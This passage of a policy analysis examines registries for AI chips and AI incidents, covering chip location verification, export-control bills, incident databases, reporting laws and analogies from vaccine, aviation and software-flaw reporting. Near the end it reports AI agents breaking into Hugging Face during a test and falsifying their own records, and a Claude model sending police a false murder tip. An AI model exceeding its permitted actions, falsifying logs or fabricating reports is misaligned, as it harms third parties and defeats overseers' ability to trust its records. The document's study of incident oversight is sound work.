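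People who know about a diversion may soon have more reason to report it. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who bring BIS credible information. Evidence from health-care fraud suggests such rewards can work.

### Measuring how far away a chip is

Location verification checks remotely where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity from a secret key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the reply sets the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

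Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler cannot fake this result, because a reply can be delayed but not made to arrive early. A slow reply proves little, because a chip in Malaysia with a poor connection could also produce one.

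The key is the weak point. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and a computer in Malaysia could then use it to respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, which is promising but is little evidence of how it would perform on millions.

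The cost looks modest. Transformer cites estimates of under $1 million for the software update and 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but finds significant shortcomings that it thinks policymakers have neglected. It recommends combining the signals with physical inspections. That seems right, since a visit is the only way to tell whether a chip that stops replying is in China, in storage or broken.

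The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By early December it was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders planned to attach to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure had a good chance of becoming law.

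Its effect would depend on which check the Commerce Department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, signals from the chips, and statements by the companies. Company statements would be little better than the old UK company register, because a shell buyer that lied on the order form would repeat the lie in its statement.

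Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner who knew the date could move chips back into the building or set out dummies. Regulations could require surprise visits without another vote in Congress, since "periodic" does not rule them out. Rehman also objects that this version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original.

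### Who rents the computing power

A chip can stay where its owner says it is while a customer in another country uses it over the internet. Location checks cannot detect this, and American export controls have mostly governed where chips go, not who uses them remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as three separate things to verify.

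President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to collect some of this information. It required notices about large models, and it required anyone who owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, or between 50,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, depending on how one counts operations. In September 2024 BIS proposed making both kinds of notice quarterly.

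The order also asked for rules on cloud providers, which rent out computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers collect each foreign customer's name, address and payment details, verify the customer's identity, and find out who really owned the account. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

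Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The cloud proposal also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so it kept part of its legal basis. The government's duty to collect cluster reports ended before it had a settled system for checking them, so there is no evidence of how truthful the reports would have been.

Identity checks by cloud providers would resemble wage reports by employers in some ways, because someone other than the customer would file them. A provider knows how many chips each account uses and for how long, and needs those figures for billing. Large training runs also need thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so a customer can't easily split one run among ten providers. But the provider earns money from the customer, so it has a financial reason not to ask awkward questions, as AdRev did with MediaMuv.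 The customer's stated purpose would be the hardest part to check, since the same chips can train a chatbot or simulate the climate.

Rules for American providers would not cover a foreign company that buys chips legally and rents them out. If such companies don't have to identify their customers, people who want to stay anonymous will go to them, as spammers moved from .cn to .ru. One remedy is to make customer checks a condition of selling the chips abroad.

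### Chips made outside the scheme

A registry that records chips at the factory still depends on the manufacturer knowing who is buying them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports allegations that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If the allegations are true, such a registry could have listed each of those chips with a correct serial number and a false owner from the day it was made.

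China also makes its own AI chips, and no American rule could put those on a registry. In 2025 Transformer described them as far behind American chips in quality and scale, and reported efforts to triple production in 2026. The older chips that Shavit mentions are another gap. These gaps make it hard to prove that a country has no hidden computing power, but they matter less for narrower tasks, such as checking whether an American company owns enough chips to have crossed a compute threshold for models.

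### Secrecy, and who keeps the record

A public directory of chips would reveal how much computing power AI companies have, which they keep secret from their rivals. A confidential registry, open only to officials and inspectors, would avoid most of that harm, but outsiders could not spot false entries. Shavit's plan protects the models themselves by having inspectors check training records on isolated computers that both sides trust, so inspectors never see the raw data.

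Location checks reveal much less. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says they confirm only a chip's approximate region and cannot show what it is computing, and that companies like Nvidia already collect more invasive data about their customers' chips. But John Villasenor told Marketplace (2025) that many buyers would be "rightly" uncomfortable with that level of surveillance, and that restricting access to American technology gives China more reason to invest in its own. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips.

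Manufacturers have also argued that the plan may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the required tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's own representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said the company put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about his claim. A tool that Nvidia announced in December 2025 supports his account, because it can indicate which country its customers' chips are in (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could withstand a determined smuggler.

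Hoefer, who works in government relations in Washington, thinks tracking would burden trusted American companies and do little to stop determined buyers. He prefers stricter vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. Those measures would help against shell buyers, but they rely mostly on paperwork, which was false in the cases above.

Nvidia would be the obvious company to run a chip registry, because it has the serial numbers and sales records and controls the chips' software. But it also earns money from every sale, including sales to smugglers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, cites a *New York Times* report that raises the same concern about the government's own checks. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the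 Justice Department* (2026), that account relies mostly on unnamed officials. It says Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Moving the case to criminal prosecutors does not obviously favour Nvidia or Megaspeed, so this is weak evidence of capture. It does show how closely a company and its regulator have to work together when the company holds the records.

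CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time the signals. This would stop a manufacturer from deciding which missing chips to report. The third party would still need income that did not depend on the manufacturer's approval, such as payment from a government fund financed by a fixed fee per chip, much like the fund that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors.

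## Registries of AI incidents

Registries of models and chips list things that exist before anything goes wrong, while an incident registry records what did go wrong, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a lawyer filing court papers with citations that a chatbot invented. Outsiders may report something that never happened, wrongly blame AI for an event, or report the same event many times, while developers tend to leave incidents out. The developer often knows the most about an incident but also has the most reason to keep quiet.

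### Two collections built from the news

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An entry needs a specific event, and harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A paper about a theoretical weakness doesn't qualify, and neither does an outage that only annoyed users, even if it affected thousands.

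The editors record each event separately from the documents about it. If ten newspapers cover one crash, the database holds one incident with ten reports attached, and a later lawsuit becomes the eleventh report. This deals with duplicates, but someone has to search the archive for every submission. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would match new reports to existing incidents. The editors also revise or remove an entry if the evidence for it is discredited, for instance because a forensic report turns out to be forged.

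The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that listed about 16,379 incidents and hazards in July 2026, roughly ten times that number. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor detects events from a feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day. AI also writes the summaries and the reason for each label. One OECD entry from September 2026 is a speech in which the UN's human rights chief called for action on AI risks, not an event that harmed anyone.

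The tenfold gap comes largely from these methods, so neither total measures how common AI incidents are. Atherton and McGregor warn that English-language news and prominent companies are probably over-represented, and they warn against comparing companies by their incident counts. For example, with invented figures, a company with 10 incidents and 20 million users has five times as many incidents per user as one with 50 incidents and 500 million users.

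A collection built from news also misses incidents that journalists never hear about. The Decoder reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving AI agents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

### What the law asks of developers

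Legal reporting duties are meant to overcome the developers' silence. The table compares them with the open collections.

| | Who reports | Deadline | What the public sees | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | None | Every entry and its sources | Editors, against published sources |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | None | Every entry | Software, which gives a reason for each label |
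| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the widest harms | No public list | The provider investigates, then a national authority |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and the public | 15 days for developers, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | 72 hours | Yearly report | New office in the financial regulator |

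California's emergency office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so users have a right to file reports but no assurance that anyone will read them.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate EU duty to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The duty in the table was due to start in August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) gives that date as December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028.

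The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

California lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This fourth kind is the most useful for learning about danger early, but the developer decides whether the risk was materially greater.

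The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or establishes what happened, so a company that rarely reads its logs can meet a 15-day deadline and still report an incident months after it occurred.

### Vaccine reports, open to everyone

Older reporting systems have faced the same two errors. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies have run since 1990, accepts reports from anyone about anything that happened after a vaccination, without proof that the vaccine caused it. James Laidler, an American doctor, once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff deleted it only after they phoned him and he agreed.

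VAERS accepts almost everything so that officials can spot unusual patterns early. In 1999, when it held just 15 reports of a rare bowel blockage in babies who had received a new rotavirus vaccine, officials suspended their recommendation of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 babies.

The same openness makes the totals easy to misuse. In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after a Covid vaccination, about 30 a day. The number came from VAERS. More than 140 million Americans had received at least one dose by then, and about nine in every 1,000 Americans die each year. Even if the vaccines had been harmless, the number who would have died within a week of their first dose is roughly

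140 million × 0.009 ÷ 52 ≈ 24,000

This ignores differences in age and health between the vaccinated and everyone else, but it shows that 3,362 reports are not evidence of harm. The reports are not evidence of safety either, because people report some events far more often than others. In 1995 Rosenthal and Chen estimated that VAERS received reports of 72 percent of the polio cases caused by the oral vaccine and less than 1 percent of the rashes that followed the measles vaccine.

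Health officials can test a pattern in VAERS against the medical records of millions of patients. A similar test of AI incident reports would mostly need usage logs, which belong to the AI companies.

### Pilots who report themselves

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

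The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot who reports a violation within ten days avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, involved no accident or crime, and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot with questions before they remove the identifying details and return the slip with the pilot's name.

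ASRS receives around 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. Pilots report candidly because filing gives them limited immunity. In the terms of the earlier model, this turns a duty registry partly into a benefit registry, and the benefit is small enough that few people would invent a violation to get it. But nobody verifies most reports, and pilots choose what to send, so the total can't show whether flying is becoming safer. Accidents go to separate investigators, who can demand evidence.

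*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a way to encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes improving the AI Act by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities.

The comparison with pilots is imperfect because ASRS protects individuals, most of whom made an honest mistake during a flight, whereas an AI incident may result from a company's decision to release a product early. Immunity for that decision would be much harder to defend, but it would be easier to protect the engineer who reports the incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how EU aviation law already makes some reports compulsory while requiring that identities be removed from reports and that honest reporters go unpunished.

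### Software flaws, numbered by the vendors

Since 1999 the CVE list has given each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the list with US government money. The list grew by about 40,000 flaws in 2024. To keep up, MITRE lets more than 400 organisations issue numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products.

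A vendor knows its product best but has a reason to play down its flaws, and outsiders can exaggerate them. In 2023 an unknown person obtained a CVE number for an old and fairly ordinary bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, without telling curl's developers. The US government's vulnerability database first listed the bug's severity as 9.8 out of 10, and the rating fell to 3.3 after the developers protested. The entry remains, marked as disputed. The curl project then became a numbering authority itself, partly to prevent a repeat.

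Linux's developers also became a numbering authority in early 2024, but they number almost any bug fix that might affect security, which produces thousands of entries a year. A careful vendor can therefore look much worse than a secretive one. The same could happen to an AI developer that reported every near miss.

CVE also depends heavily on a single funder. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The government extended it for 11 months just before it expired, and some members of CVE's board announced a foundation to make the list less dependent on one government.

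### Floods of AI-written reports

The curl project, which paid rewards for reports of real security flaws, offers some of the best evidence on AI-written reports because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures. He wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI "slop", plausible text about flaws that did not exist. Only about 5 percent of all submissions described a real vulnerability.

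At that rate, the team reads 20 reports to find one real flaw. If three people each spend an hour on a report, they spend 60 hours for each real flaw. A report's sender may have spent a few minutes on it. The project couldn't make senders put in more effort, so Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026, which lowered B, the gain from a false claim.

AI-written reports can be useful. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search curl's code and sent Stenberg a list that led to dozens of fixes. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so maintainers may now struggle more with the number of true reports than with false ones.

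AI incident registries could also be flooded with false reports. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists many places to report a flaw or incident, including forms run by Google, Anthropic and the AI Incident Database. Someone with a chatbot could send the same invented story to all of them. The AI Incident Database has some protection because its entries rely on published sources, though an AI-generated news site could supply those too.

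### A false report that nobody intended

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic, the model's developer, had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

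Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip only on October 7, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days, though news reports put it at two months.

The usual calculation behind a false claim doesn't apply here, because no person expected to gain anything. A fine would not have deterred the model, although it might have led the company to write tighter instructions or check its logs sooner. A spam filter stopped this tip, but it might not stop a more detailed story with a name attached.

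The tip injured nobody, so it probably would not have met the EU or California definitions of a reportable incident. Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, along with other cases, and told each government agency involved. The AI Incident Database might accept it as a near harm. Atherton and McGregor use that term when something outside the AI system prevents the damage, as the police's spam filter arguably did.

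### A checked account of the Hugging Face break-in

Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, is the most thoroughly checked public account of an AI incident so far.

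Three researchers, one of them from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in all. The plan had been for two days, but METR raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data. The researchers examined about 1,300 full records of individual agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to each other. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

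Its limits are just as informative:

- OpenAI set the dates in scope, which excluded earlier incidents and a later compromise of its own systems. Its investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. As in its later work at Anthropic, METR could say whether redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it wrote that, apart from the ones it had noted, none did.
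- The records were too long to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them. The main one was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the break-in, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.
- The agents had worked on ways to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the records it assessed.

The last two problems hardly arise in the older systems, since a vaccine, for example, cannot edit a patient's file. An AI system might alter the records of what it did, so an incident registry may need evidence from a source the AI could not reach, such as the logs of the company it attacked.

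METR also writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of its choices in drafting and redacting, though it stands by its conclusions. This shows the weakness of investigation by invitation. American air-crash investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they do not depend on airlines to invite them back.

### Alleged, confirmed or disputed

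A registry that accepts unverified reports needs some way to show how far to trust each one. The existing systems do it differently:

| Registry | How it marks doubt | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VAERS | One general warning about all reports | People quote the totals without it |
| CVE | A "disputed" tag, or "rejected" for withdrawn entries | A disputed entry can stay that way indefinitely |
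| AI Incident Database | Wording such as "allegedly" in titles | Hard to sort or count by status |
| OECD monitor | An AI-written reason for each label | The reason may repeat an error in the article |

The AI Incident Database has the most careful rules for wording claims. Editors use "allegedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit, state an event as fact once the company admits it, and name the court or regulator that formally finds a violation. They still use "allegedly" if the company settles without admitting the claim.

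The EU's draft reporting form is weaker in this respect. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider must update its report every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The law firm suggests that the form has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, interim or final. An official could therefore mistake a first guess for a settled finding.

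A single label is also too coarse, because an entry contains several claims. The Philadelphia police found the tip in their own records, so two sources confirm that it exists. The claims that Claude wrote it, and why, come from Anthropic's account. For the Hugging Face break-in, METR's records support the sequence of events well, but the agents' motives are METR's interpretation, and METR did not set out to assess the damage to Hugging Face. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. Separate labels for the event, the AI's role, the cause and the harm would show which claims are uncertain, but would mean more work for editors.

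### Public or confidential reports

Companies are more likely to report candidly if rivals, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read their reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting. The paper recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to researchers trying to reproduce a failure, and to courts. Public reports would avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each contains several cases.

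That works for aviation, with its 100,000 reports a year, but it would work less well for frontier AI. If a dozen developers filed a total of 30 reports a year and a regulator sorted them into ten categories, each category would hold about three. Readers who followed the news could often guess the company, and they would learn almost nothing from broader categories. California's yearly summary could have this problem.

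Publishing more detail also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Anthropic judged that Claude's misconduct in a set of cybersecurity incidents was narrow in scope, and released the transcript of one case so that others could build on its analysis. Readers can check the company's judgement of that one case, which they couldn't do if a summary gave only its category. But a full transcript may show an attacker how to repeat the attack, or expose a victim's data, so transcripts can't be published for every incident.

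The people affected by an incident need to know about it in either system. Philadelphia police found the false tip because Anthropic told them where to look, and they could not have found it from an anonymised summary a year later.
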